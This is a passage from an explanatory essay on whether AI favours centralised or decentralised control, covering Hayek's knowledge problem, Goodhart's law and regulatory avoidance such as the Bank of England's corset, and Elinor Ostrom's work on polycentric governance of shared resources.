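According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI favours the centre in two ways. One is that it makes local knowledge transferable. A shopkeeper may once have been the only one who knew that a customer liked peppermint ice cream, but a retailer's head office can now learn this from sales records. If headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the first condition, λ > 1 + 3α, applies again.

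The other is by letting headquarters handle more information. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can process only K of them. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is better when

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 100 cafés and α at 0.5, a headquarters that can process 20 of them needs λ above 7.6. If AI lets it process all 100, the threshold falls to 1.5. The formula exaggerates this effect because it assumes that a centrally owned café that headquarters can't process gains nothing from working with it. If such a café could carry on as before and miss only the benefits of coordination, the threshold for a headquarters that can process 20 would be about 3.6.

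Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their most direct evidence is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said its co-founder Debbi Fields. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Across American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

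The figures for whole industries are weaker evidence. They mostly reflect the effects of older computers, and you can't tell from a firm's size who makes its decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research attributing most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to chains expanding into new areas. A chain can expand this way and still let local managers choose the stock. A better test would be to record who sets prices, stock and staffing in similar branches before and after a firm adopts AI.

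### How AI could strengthen local actors

AI can also move knowledge from the centre to local decision-makers. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a discussion of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters often holds the tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI gave a café owner that expertise, she might no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility but still expect centralisation where coordination matters a lot.

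In their model, Goldfarb's café owner would have a higher α. If AI raised α from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold for λ in the two-café case would rise from 2.5 to 3.7. AI could also raise λ by helping headquarters coordinate, and nothing in the model suggests that either number would rise faster than the other.

Goldfarb supports his case with an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. He also cites a survey finding that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. Platforms such as Shopify already provide small sellers with payment and logistics tools while leaving business decisions to them. These platforms are incomplete evidence for his case, however, because they own the tools and can change the terms. Goldfarb accepts that the outcome depends on regulation and on competition between AI developers, and warns that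 wider access would also help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other forces against centralisation. People may remain better at reading faces, handling objects and dealing with rare cases. Laws may require a human decision, and people may want a human judge or therapist. Even if AI made every decision, distance would favour some local control, since a spacecraft on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. (They give the round-trip delay as 4.3 to 21 minutes, but that is roughly the one-way delay.) They also expect local decisions to be useful in turbulent periods, though they think all these exceptions will cover a shrinking share of the economy.

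Goldfarb doubts that a model of one organisation supports broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism, and this doubt seems right. Walmart plans a great deal internally, but it buys lorries, rents land and hires staff at prices it doesn't set alone. Its success shows that a very large organisation can coordinate centrally within a market, but it doesn't test Mises's claim about an economy with no market for machines or materials.

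### Whether AI answers Hayek

Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that proposals to plan with modern computers repeat Lange's mistake. They say planners would be computing with data, but the knowledge that matters emerges only when people exchange property. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reply that technological advances do affect whether planning is feasible. Which side is right depends on which obstacle to planning is being considered.

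In 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek to support its claim that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting". DBx (2026) quotes the company on the blog Cafe Hayek and adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

That comparison fails for knowledge that is merely scattered or short-lived, because an abacus can't read a till or track a ship. Sensors can now report many of the facts in Hayek's own examples, such as surplus stock and half-empty ships, as they change. A signal still takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world by optical fibre. That delay hardly matters for restocking a shop, but it does for braking, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour would move nearly 3 metres before a reply arrived.

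Machine learning has also made tacit knowledge less of an obstacle. Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, and self-driving cars haven't refuted him, because they learn largely from examples. But a planner can use a skill that nobody has put into words, as long as it works. The Cosmos Institute essay replies that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, while the bank manager interprets another person's intentions. It adds that somebody always chooses the training data.

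The point about data is the stronger one, but a video of the meeting would capture many cues that nobody had thought to select. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay objected that predictions that AI will excel at one thing and fail at another have often been wrong over the past decade. A bank could test the claim by giving a model recordings of loan meetings and comparing its forecasts of default with the managers'. The test would cover only borrowers who got loans, because nobody finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

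AI helps least with knowledge that doesn't exist yet. The essay's example is the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The essay claims that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have produced it. But Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and a system that tracked behaviour might have suggested the same product. It still couldn't have established that the product would sell until somebody sold it. The example also weakens the case against central direction, because Morita overruled the rest of his company. The market left other firms free to try something else, and it limited the loss mainly to Sony if he was wrong.

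*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint, argues that language models condense patterns from data that markets produced and can't generate the forward-looking knowledge that entrepreneurs discover. A model may estimate the value of a used lathe very well because people have bought and sold thousands of them. If the state took over every lathe and the trading stopped, the estimates would gradually go out of date. Planners could try to replace the missing prices with Lange's adjustments, or with what New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* calls digital "feedback infrastructure", but no one has yet shown that either works in a real economy.

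None of this proves that central planning is impossible. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli (2024) thinks that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that it is impossible in principle. Hayek called it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could reach the market's solution. Another reader of the Cosmos Institute essay pointed out that its arguments rule out a totally planned economy but not one far more centralised than today's, which is all Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict.

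The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) has a different objection to planning by AI. He argues that Stalin had enough information to prevent the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, but used it to extract as much grain as possible. In Ashby's terms, the survival of Ukrainian peasants was not one of Stalin's essential variables. This is a reason to fear a well-informed planner, whether or not planning can work.

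Acemoglu also worries that markets may stop using knowledge in a decentralised way, because a large share of humanity could get its information from the same AI model. Suppose the 100 firms looking for a new product all ask one model what to try. They would still have separate owners and risk their own money. But if the model gave them all the same answer, the chance that at least one would succeed could fall from 87% to little more than 2%.

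## Allowing for people who adapt to being regulated

Even if a planner collected all the knowledge that Hayek thought no single mind could have, people would still change their behaviour once they saw the plan. In Ashby's game, the table is complete before play begins. D can choose any row but can't add one, so R could publish its whole strategy and still win. People, however, can add rows by reading a rule, finding what it doesn't cover and inventing a move that nobody had listed. If the regulator develops a response, they may invent another move, so control creates some of the variety that the regulator has to match.

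### Goodhart, Campbell, Lucas and Kane

In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money. Each country tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily until then. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and the targeted measures had done worst. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that this fitted "Goodhart's law", that any pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, that he meant this as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation.

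Later versions are worded less cautiously. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes a 1984 version in which the pattern "will collapse". The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Some of these breakdowns can happen without anyone adapting. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms, and only the adversarial one involves people inventing new moves. A basketball team that recruits by height could run into all four. The tallest recruits won't be exactly the best players (regressional). The very tallest people may have medical problems that stop them playing (extremal). Giving a player thick soles raises his measured height but not his skill (causal). Candidates who hear about the test may arrive in thick soles (adversarial).

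The central banks probably suffered from the first mechanism as well as the last. If you pick the steadiest of several measures, some of its steadiness is likely to be luck. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports that the targeted measure behaved differently from the others in each of the several countries compared. It presents this as a sign that people respond to targeting, but picking a lucky measure could produce the same pattern. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), earlier mathematical work found that Goodhart's law holds in some cases and not in others, depending on how extreme a measure's errors can be relative to the goal.

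The American psychologist Donald Campbell was more concerned with damage to the activity being measured. Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". If schools teach only what is in the test, the scores become a worse guide to what pupils know, as Goodhart would expect, and the pupils also get a worse education, as Campbell's law predicts.

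In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a more theoretical point, that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Such models summarise how people behaved under the old policy, but people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do. Suppose households have long spent 90p of each extra pound they earn. A government might then expect a one-off payment of £100 to raise spending by £90. But if earlier increases in income were mostly permanent, households may spend only £20 of the payment and save the rest. The forecast would then be wrong even though nobody had cheated and spending was never a target. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's critique but is broader, because officials also adapt. An authority that wants to claim success may overlook signs that someone is manipulating its figures.

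The economist Edward Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, describes a cycle in which a rule burdens firms, firms find ways around it, and officials write new rules that firms then try to get around. He distinguishes avoidance, which obeys a rule's words while defeating its purpose, from evasion, which breaks the rule. Avoidance is usually quick and inventive, while new rules take a long time. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, had suggested that bank managers adapt better than the agencies overseeing them, and that rapid change makes managers respond sooner and regulators later.

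Delay also makes loopholes harder to close. The US government insures each depositor's money at a bank only up to a limit. Kane describes a company called Promontory, whose network splits a large deposit among many banks so that the government insures as much as $50 million of it. More than 3,000 institutions had joined, and Kane argues that authorities are reluctant to reverse an innovation once so many people use it.

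Governments don't always complete the cycle. Albers, Nützenadel and Scheib, in *Has the Regulatory Cycle Weakened?*, measured bank regulation in 14 countries over a century. They found that deregulation was associated with more risk-taking and credit, but that governments' responses to financial crises had changed significantly over time.

### The Bank of England's corset

British banks went through several rounds of Kane's cycle between 1973 and 1980. In 1973 their lending to the private sector grew by 33%. They funded it by bidding for large deposits, which helped M3, the broad measure of money, grow by 28%. Some of this growth was artificial, because the best customers could borrow from one bank at a fixed margin and deposit the money elsewhere at a higher rate.

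That December the authorities introduced what became known as the corset. If a bank's interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate (8% over the first six months), it had to deposit money at the Bank of England without earning interest. The required amount rose from 5% to 50% of the excess as the excess grew. The Bank of England's *Credit control* explained the plan and predicted that it would distort banking less than rigid ceilings would. The authorities applied the corset three times, the last from June 1978 to June 1980.

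The banks found several ways to get around it. In its 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, the Bank of England gives most attention to the "bill leak". Instead of lending to a company, a bank would guarantee the company's written promise to pay, and an investor would buy that promise rather than make a deposit. The company got its money, and the investor held something almost as safe and as easy to sell as a bank's own certificate of deposit. But the bank had not made a loan or taken a deposit, so the transaction did not appear in the figures for the corset or the money supply.

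| Date | Guaranteed bills held outside the banks |
|---|---|
| Early 1978, corset off | £150 million |
| Third quarter of 1978, corset on | £710 million |
| Second quarter of 1980, just before abolition | Nearly £2,700 million |
| After abolition | Under £500 million |

The rise and fall are good evidence that the control created most of this activity. Banks also changed the timing of their deposits. Before the third corset, many expected the authorities to bring it back, and a bank that started with more deposits would have a higher limit. Between July 1977 and June 1978, the deposits that the corset covered grew by 21%, while the broad money supply grew by 14%. The authorities responded by basing the new limits on average deposits from November 1977 to April 1978, before the announcement.

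Then in October 1979 the government abolished exchange controls, so British customers could use banks abroad. The Governor asked British banks not to avoid the corset by recording business offshore, but he had no such influence over foreign banks. The authorities abolished the corset in June 1980, and within about a month the deposits it had covered rose by roughly 14%.

The Bank of England judged the corset largely effective at restraining large deposits, and few banks paid penalties until near the end. It also admitted that nobody could know how the money supply would have grown without the corset. The Bank argued persuasively that the corset worked because parallel markets take time and money to set up, so a temporary control can have a real effect before they develop. By the same reasoning, direct controls might have to change every few years to remain effective.

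### Soviet managers and their targets

Soviet factory managers had similar reasons to adapt, and planners depended on them for information. Managers usually earned a bonus for meeting the plan, so they wanted one that was easy to meet. To get it, they hid part of what their factories could produce and asked for more materials and workers than they needed.

Even managers who preferred to be honest could be pushed into padding their requests. Suppose a factory needs 100 tonnes of steel and its manager asks for 120. If planners suspect padding and cut every request by a sixth, the factory gets the 100 tonnes it needs. A manager with the same need who honestly asked for 100 would get about 83 and might miss the target.

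Planners also tended to base each year's target on the previous year's result, a practice that became known as the ratchet. Suppose a factory can make 120 machines a year and its target is 100. The manager gets 1,000 roubles for meeting the target and 20 more for each extra machine. If the factory makes 120, the bonus is 1,400 roubles, but the target rises to 120 and stays there. Any breakdown now makes the factory miss its target. If that happens every other year, the manager can expect about 3,400 roubles over five years. If the factory instead makes two machines more than the target each year, its output reaches only 110 by the fifth year, but the manager gets 5,200 roubles over the same period.

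Faster computers wouldn't have solved this, because a machine that could balance 12 million products in under a minute would have balanced the padded figures as quickly as the true ones.

### Drivers and their app

Ride-hailing companies use algorithms to manage drivers. Their apps raise fares when passengers outnumber the available drivers, which attracts more drivers. In 2019 a local television station reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, had learned to create a shortage themselves. Just before flights landed, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two. Fares rose, and they switched the apps back on to collect the higher fares. The drivers said they did it because the companies paid them too little.

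One driver could not have done this alone, because if one of 100 waiting drivers logs off, the app still has 99. The drivers had to act together, which is the kind of large-scale behaviour that Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's multiscale law describes. The algorithm also now had to distinguish real shortages from staged ones. The company could ignore shortages shorter than five minutes, but the drivers could then stay offline for six, and passengers would wait longer during real shortages.

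### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem called strategic classification. For example, a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, and applicants change what they can to get a better score, weighing the benefit of each change against the effort it takes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) simulates applicants who can change their number of credit lines but not their age. Under its assumptions, doubling the weight the model gives a feature doubles how far applicants shift it. Applicants therefore most distort the features the bank relies on most, if they can change them at all.

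Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. If a bank charges risky borrowers more interest, for example, the extra cost may push them into default. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new data. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that result from using them, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of the model's error. Each round of retraining chooses the settings that would have worked best on the latest data:

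$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the settings converge to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the strength of people's response, measured as the furthest the data can move when the settings change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high γ means that error rises steeply as the settings move away from their best values. β limits how much a change in the data or the settings can alter the slope of the loss. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the condition ensures that the distance keeps shrinking.

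Suppose, for example, that a navigation app predicts the delay on a road. The delay is 30 minutes if the app predicts none, and each minute of predicted delay persuades enough drivers to avoid the road to cut the real delay by ε minutes. Each day the app predicts the delay it observed the day before. If the app minimises squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1.

| ε | Successive predictions (minutes) | Outcome |
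|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 30, 15, 22.5, 18.8 | Settles at 20 |
| 0.9 | 0, 30, 3, 27.3, 5.4 | Settles slowly at 15.8 |
| 1 | 0, 30, 0, 30, 0 | Never settles |

Retraining every hour instead of every day wouldn't help in the last case. The app would only alternate faster.

The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining can also converge without it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee disappears if any assumption fails. But *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some losses without the required curvature, by changing the assumption about how the data respond. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the condition can allow people to respond more strongly if part of the data never reacts. If that part is always at least half, the limit on ε doubles.

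A stable model may still be bad. For example, the bank's forecasts could be perfectly accurate because its interest rates are ruining the borrowers it expected to default.

The theory also leaves out the moves that matter most to Kane. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data every time it is used, so people can react to a model but can't learn new ways around it between uses. The Bank of England thought that people learned how to get around direct controls, so the same control could work less well in its second year than in its first. The theorem therefore covers people who choose among known moves better than people who invent new ones.

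### The loophole race

Whether a regulator can keep up with people who invent loopholes depends largely on how many new ones appear for each one it closes. Suppose 20 loopholes are open, and the regulator can close up to 20 a year. If each closure leads to 1.5 new loopholes on average, the regulator closes 20 in the first year and 30 appear, leaving 30 open. If each closure leads to only 0.5, the number open falls.

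| Most it can close in a year | New loopholes per closure | Open at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 65 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

If closing one loophole leads people to find more than one new one on average, doubling the regulator's capacity to close loopholes makes the problem worse. To reduce the number of loopholes, the regulator has to get that average below one.

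This model is crude. Loopholes differ in size, so replacing a large one with three tiny ones may be progress. A loophole that stays open for a week also does less harm than one that lasts for years. New technology creates loopholes too, even when no old ones are closed. If it created ten a year, the third case would stay at 20 loopholes instead of falling towards zero.

Better prediction could help the regulator find and close loopholes sooner, which would increase its capacity. It could also reveal loopholes in a draft rule before anyone can use them, which would lower the replacement rate. If a model found two-thirds of the new loopholes in advance, a replacement rate of 1.5 would fall to 0.5. But banks can test the same draft with their own models. If that tripled the number of loopholes that got past the regulator, the rate would return to 1.5.

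The corset also suggests that regulators can know how people are avoiding a rule and still struggle to stop them. The bill leak was common knowledge, and people in the markets could estimate its size fairly accurately from published figures. The Bank of England could have brought these bills under the corset, but it thought companies would then have lent directly to each other, which would have been harder to measure.

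The recent research doesn't settle who would win. The 2026 convergence results are mathematical and concern known responses. In a 2026 simulation by Fernández Salguero, factories that exaggerated their reports to a planner were worse off on average because large exaggerations triggered an audit penalty. But he chose both the form of exaggeration and the penalty, and he points out that the result doesn't cover coalitions or other ways of lying. A better test would give two teams equally capable models, have one team write rules and the other try to get around them, and count the loopholes after each round.

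### Lowering the replacement rate

A broad standard leaves fewer gaps than a list of forbidden acts. Kane points out that parents can punish a child who defeats the purpose of a rule as if the child had broken it. A financial regulator with that power could treat anything that works like a deposit as a deposit. But a bank might not learn that officials disapproved of a new product until after it had introduced it, and officials could use the same discretion against firms they disliked. Governments are also more constrained than parents, because people can challenge their decisions in court and vote them out.

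A regulator can also make it less profitable to look for gaps. Soviet planners could have promised to leave the factory's target at 100 for five years. The manager could then have made 120 machines a year and earned up to 7,000 roubles instead of 5,200. But this would have worked only if managers believed the promise and planners kept it after seeing what the factory could do.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) estimates from data how people will manipulate a decision rule, and designs the rule to work well even when they know exactly what it is. This protects the rule against the kinds of manipulation included in the estimates, but not necessarily against new ones.

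Random checks remove the advantage of knowing when to behave. The corset's figures depended on a known day each month, and the Bank of England thought some banks may have persuaded customers to borrow elsewhere over that day. Choosing the date at random afterwards would have made this much harder. Random checks also let a few inspectors cover many firms. If a manager gains 1,000 roubles by hiding capacity and inspectors catch one offender in 20, a fine of more than 20,000 roubles makes hiding it unprofitable on average.

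None of this stops people from wanting to escape a rule they resent. Kane notes that once a child prefers to behave as the parents ask, the parents no longer have to enforce it. The same should be true of adults who think a rule is fair, and they may be more likely to think so if they helped write it. The airport drivers looked for a way to raise fares because they thought their pay was too low. If the company had paid them enough, it might have had fewer tricks to detect.

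## Dividing the regulation among many centres

A regulator can leave some disturbances for others to handle. Under Beer's viable system model, each bakery in a chain would deal with its own broken ovens and refer to head office only the problems it can't solve. Some economists and political scientists go further and argue that a society can regulate much of its life with no central authority, or with many partly independent authorities.

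### Independent and coupled sites

Suppose a country has 100 towns, each town can be in any of ten conditions, and each condition needs a different response. If the towns are independent, the country has 10¹⁰⁰ possible states, or 332 bits. Nobody could write a list with a separate instruction for each state. But if each town has its own regulator with ten responses, whether a mayor or a copy of one AI, every town can respond to any condition it is in. Ashby's law still holds, because the 100 regulators have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of responses between them.

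The problem is easy because the towns are independent, though, and a central office that knew this could also solve it with only 100 lists of ten instructions, or 1,000 entries. Local regulators avoid the expense and delay of sending reports to the office and instructions back, and they can use knowledge that is hard to send.

Now suppose the towns lie along a river. Each gets between 0 and 9 units of rain a day, and its regulator keeps the streets dry by pumping the rain into the river. The 99 towns upstream all stay dry, but together they may send the last town anywhere from 0 to 891 units of water. With its own rain added, the last town's regulator faces 901 possible totals, from 0 to 900 units, and still has only ten responses.

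Making the upstream regulators more skilful wouldn't help, because they already do their job perfectly. Each town could build a pond and hold its rain until the river was low, which would make the towns nearly independent again. Otherwise they have to agree on who pumps when, or let somebody who can see the whole river decide.

### Regulation by price

Most sites in an economy are coupled because they compete for the same materials. Hayek thought that prices deal with this. In his best-known example, tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source has been lost. The users of tin don't need to know which. When the price rises, they use less tin and buy more of its substitutes. The prices of those substitutes then rise too, and the adjustment spreads to their own substitutes, although hardly anyone knows what started it.

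Suppose 1,000 firms use 10 tonnes of tin each, and a mine that produced 1,000 of the 10,000 tonnes closes. Every firm could switch to an alternative, and their costs of switching are spread evenly between £20,000 and £40,000 per tonne of tin saved. If tin used to sell for £20,000 a tonne, its price will rise to £22,000, and the 100 firms with the cheapest alternatives will stop using tin. The alternatives will cost those firms about £21 million. A government that didn't know the firms' costs might instead cut every firm's tin by 10%, and the alternatives would then cost about £30 million.

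In Ashby's terms, the firms are the regulators and the price is a filter that conveys how scarce tin has become but not why. Hayek compared a producer who watches prices to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He didn't claim that the adjustments are perfect, and he accepted that prices work less well as they become more rigid.

A planner who knew every firm's costs could pick the same 100 firms. But the planner would have to ask the firms, and a firm that wanted to keep its tin would have a good reason to exaggerate the cost of switching. When a firm decides for itself at the market price, it has a reason to estimate that cost accurately, because if it overestimates, it pays too much for tin.

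### Hayek's debt to cybernetics

Hayek later described the price system as a case of negative feedback, in which a departure from some level sets off a response that reduces the departure. *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015) traces this language to *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek's book on psychology and his first work to cite writers on cybernetics. *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice* (Lewis, 2016) also finds the influence of cybernetics in drafts of that book. The tin example dates from 1945, so cybernetics seems to have given Hayek a better vocabulary for an idea he already had.

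Hayek also read the biologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1959 compared market prices to natural selection. A trader who sets the wrong price goes bankrupt and an ill-adapted animal dies, so both systems correct errors without anyone in charge, and both are wasteful. By 1976 Hayek was arguing that markets work through disappointment, because people whose expectations turn out to be wrong adjust what they do. He never made this into a formal model, which Oliva attributes partly to his lack of technical training.

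Wiener, who founded cybernetics, rejected the idea. He wrote in 1948 that free markets have "no homeostasis whatever", meaning no ability to hold internal conditions steady, and pointed to booms and slumps. Each man may be right about a different variable. Feedback could keep the tin market stable while employment swings wildly. Feedback can also overshoot when the response comes late. If farmers all plant more potatoes after a year of high prices, they harvest them together and the price collapses.

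Hayek did accept one limit. From the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy he took the view that feedback explains how a system keeps its order under fixed rules, but not how the rules themselves change. Prices can coordinate people only if there are already laws and customs that make contracts worth signing. (Hayek, Bertalanffy and Ashby were all at a symposium on self-organisation in Illinois in 1961, but Hayek gave no paper, and the printed discussions don't record what he thought of Ashby's.)

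### What prices leave out

Prices reflect only people's decisions to buy or sell. The economist Lynne Kiesling therefore argues, in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, that prices turn only some knowledge into usable information. A diabetic with no money has no effect on the price of insulin, however badly she needs it. The price of paper doesn't include the value of the fish a mill kills downstream, unless the law makes the mill pay for them. Fernández Salguero adds that prices don't automatically reflect rights or public goods either.

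These problems come more from which variables the price signal steadies than from faults in the signal. A free market for insulin can balance supply and demand exactly while diabetics who can't afford it die. If their survival is an essential variable, somebody has to regulate it by other means, perhaps by paying for the insulin and leaving its production to the market.

### Polycentric governance

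A large American city and its suburbs may have dozens of governments, including towns, school boards and water districts. In the mid-20th century, many reformers considered this chaotic and wanted to replace it with a single authority. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren disagreed in 1961. They called such an area "polycentric", meaning that it has many formally independent centres of decision. If these centres compete, sign contracts and have somewhere to settle disputes, they may work as a coherent system. The three said research was needed to determine whether the centres in a given place do so.

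Elinor Ostrom, who received a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career on that question. She concentrated on common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and groundwater. It's hard to keep people out of these, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. The usual prediction was that users would ruin such resources unless a government or a private owner took control.

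Ostrom invoked Ashby's law explicitly, and her search for the best rules shows why it appealed to her. In case studies from around the world, her team found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may take, when and where. She gave up trying to identify the rules that go with success, because the rules that worked in one place failed in another. A ministry with a single national rulebook would have far fewer responses than these communities had between them.

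The systems that lasted did share some broader features, which she called design principles. The table lists them in the form she later adopted, with an irrigation canal used in common as the example.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which farms may use the canal and where it ends |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | A farm that takes twice the water does twice the repairs |
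| Users help make the rules | Farmers vote on the watering rota |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | The farmers hire the guard |
| Penalties that start low and rise | A warning, then a small fine, then a large one |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A weekly meeting at the canal |
| A government that lets users make rules | Officials don't overturn the rota |
| Nested layers where the resource is part of something larger | Canals on one river send delegates to a joint committee |

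Ostrom drew these principles from past successes and failures, so they needed checking against other cases. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies in 2009, and about two-thirds supported the principles. Monitoring by users also helps against people who look for ways round a rule, because their neighbours are well placed to notice.

### Evidence from police forces and canals

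In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments of different sizes that served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Across a range of indicators, they found no case in which a large centralised department did better, although reformers had expected large departments to be more efficient than small ones. In a wider study of 80 metropolitan areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people.

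The wider study also found that size helps with some tasks. Areas with many separate patrol forces were more efficient, but so were areas where only a few organisations ran the radio systems and crime laboratories. This roughly fits the multiscale law, since patrols have to respond to conditions on each street, while fingerprints need much the same treatment wherever they come from.

Matching neighbourhoods can't remove every difference between them. Ostrom herself thought that small governments work well partly because dissatisfied residents move to places they prefer. If so, some small departments may have looked good because they served people who had chosen to live there.

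The evidence on irrigation began with 47 systems described in earlier case studies. Of the 25 that farmers managed, 18 (72%) performed well. In her summary, Ostrom reports that seven of the 12 systems managed by governments performed well, but she gives the rate as 40%, when seven out of 12 is 58%. With so few systems, the difference between farmer and government management could be due to chance, whichever figure is correct.

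Nepal provided a much better test, because it has many canals run by farmers and many run by the government. In 1998, Wai Fung Lam compared their physical condition, the water that reached farmers at the far end and the crops they grew. After allowing for differences in terrain and other surroundings, he found that farmer-run systems did significantly better on all three. Later work with 229 systems also found that farmer-run systems did better. These comparisons may overstate the farmers' advantage, because canals they built badly could have disappeared before anyone studied them, while a government can keep a bad canal in its records for decades.

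Experiments avoid that difficulty. In one design, eight people each divide their tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool whose return per token falls as they put more into it. If each safe token pays 5 and each pool token pays 23 − X/4, where X is the total in the pool, the group does best with 36 tokens in the pool, which earn 324 more than they would in the safe investment. If all eight look after themselves, the total should be 64, and the gain only 128. As in the river problem, each person's best response makes everyone else worse off.

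Players who couldn't communicate put in even more than 64. Those who could talk face to face earned far more, though nothing bound them to keep their promises. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own fines earned 90% of the best possible return. But groups that could fine each other without talking used fines so heavily that they were worse off.

Juan-Camilo Cardenas and two colleagues ran a similar game in Colombia with villagers who depended on local resources. Players in five villages could talk, while those in five others faced an official limit set at the ideal level, with a one in 16 chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the official limit took more from the imaginary forest than those who could talk. Stricter enforcement might have worked better, but the experimenters chose an inspection rate they thought realistic for a poor rural area.

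### What dividing the work costs

These successes mostly involve people who share a resource, can meet each other and will suffer if they ruin it. The towns on the river differ because those upstream can ignore flooding downstream. A centre that bears only part of the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it, and if the harm crosses a border, the victims may have nobody to complain to.

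Small centres may also be easier to capture. A landowner who employs half a village can probably control its water committee, but would find a national ministry much harder to control. But someone who does capture the ministry gains power over every village at once.

Local failures can spread as well. If 100 equal firms each have output that varies independently by 10%, their combined output varies by only 1%. But if they all depend on one supplier whose deliveries vary by 10%, the total can vary by 10% too. Among banks, a failure can grow as it spreads. Every bank that sells assets to protect itself may be responding sensibly to its own situation, but the sales push down prices and weaken other banks. If each failure causes 0.5 more on average, one initial failure leads to a total of two, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 1 or above the whole system may fail.

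Fernández Salguero lists more ordinary drawbacks: duplication, inconsistent standards, delay and too many bodies with a veto. If a new railway needs the consent of ten authorities and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is about 35%. Some disturbances also need one large response. If ten towns each build a tenth of a sea wall to a different height, the wall protects them only about as well as its lowest section.

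### Nesting

The usual reply to these objections is to nest centres inside larger ones. Hamilton and colleagues describe this pattern in federal countries, where states run schools and local infrastructure and the national government handles defence. Each level deals with the problems it can and leaves the rest to the level above.

Suppose that on any day each of 100 towns needs between 0 and 9 emergency pumps, with every number equally likely. If the towns don't share, each needs nine to cover every day, or 900 in total. If each keeps four and they share a reserve of 210, they need only 610, and the reserve will run out on fewer than one day in 1,000. On an average day, half the towns need nothing from the reserve.

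Sharing pumps works only because the towns' bad days are independent. If one storm hits all of them and each needs nine pumps, they will be 290 short, however well they share. They would then need help from other regions, which requires another level of regulation. A pandemic or a war may reach the top level, where there is nobody left to ask for help.

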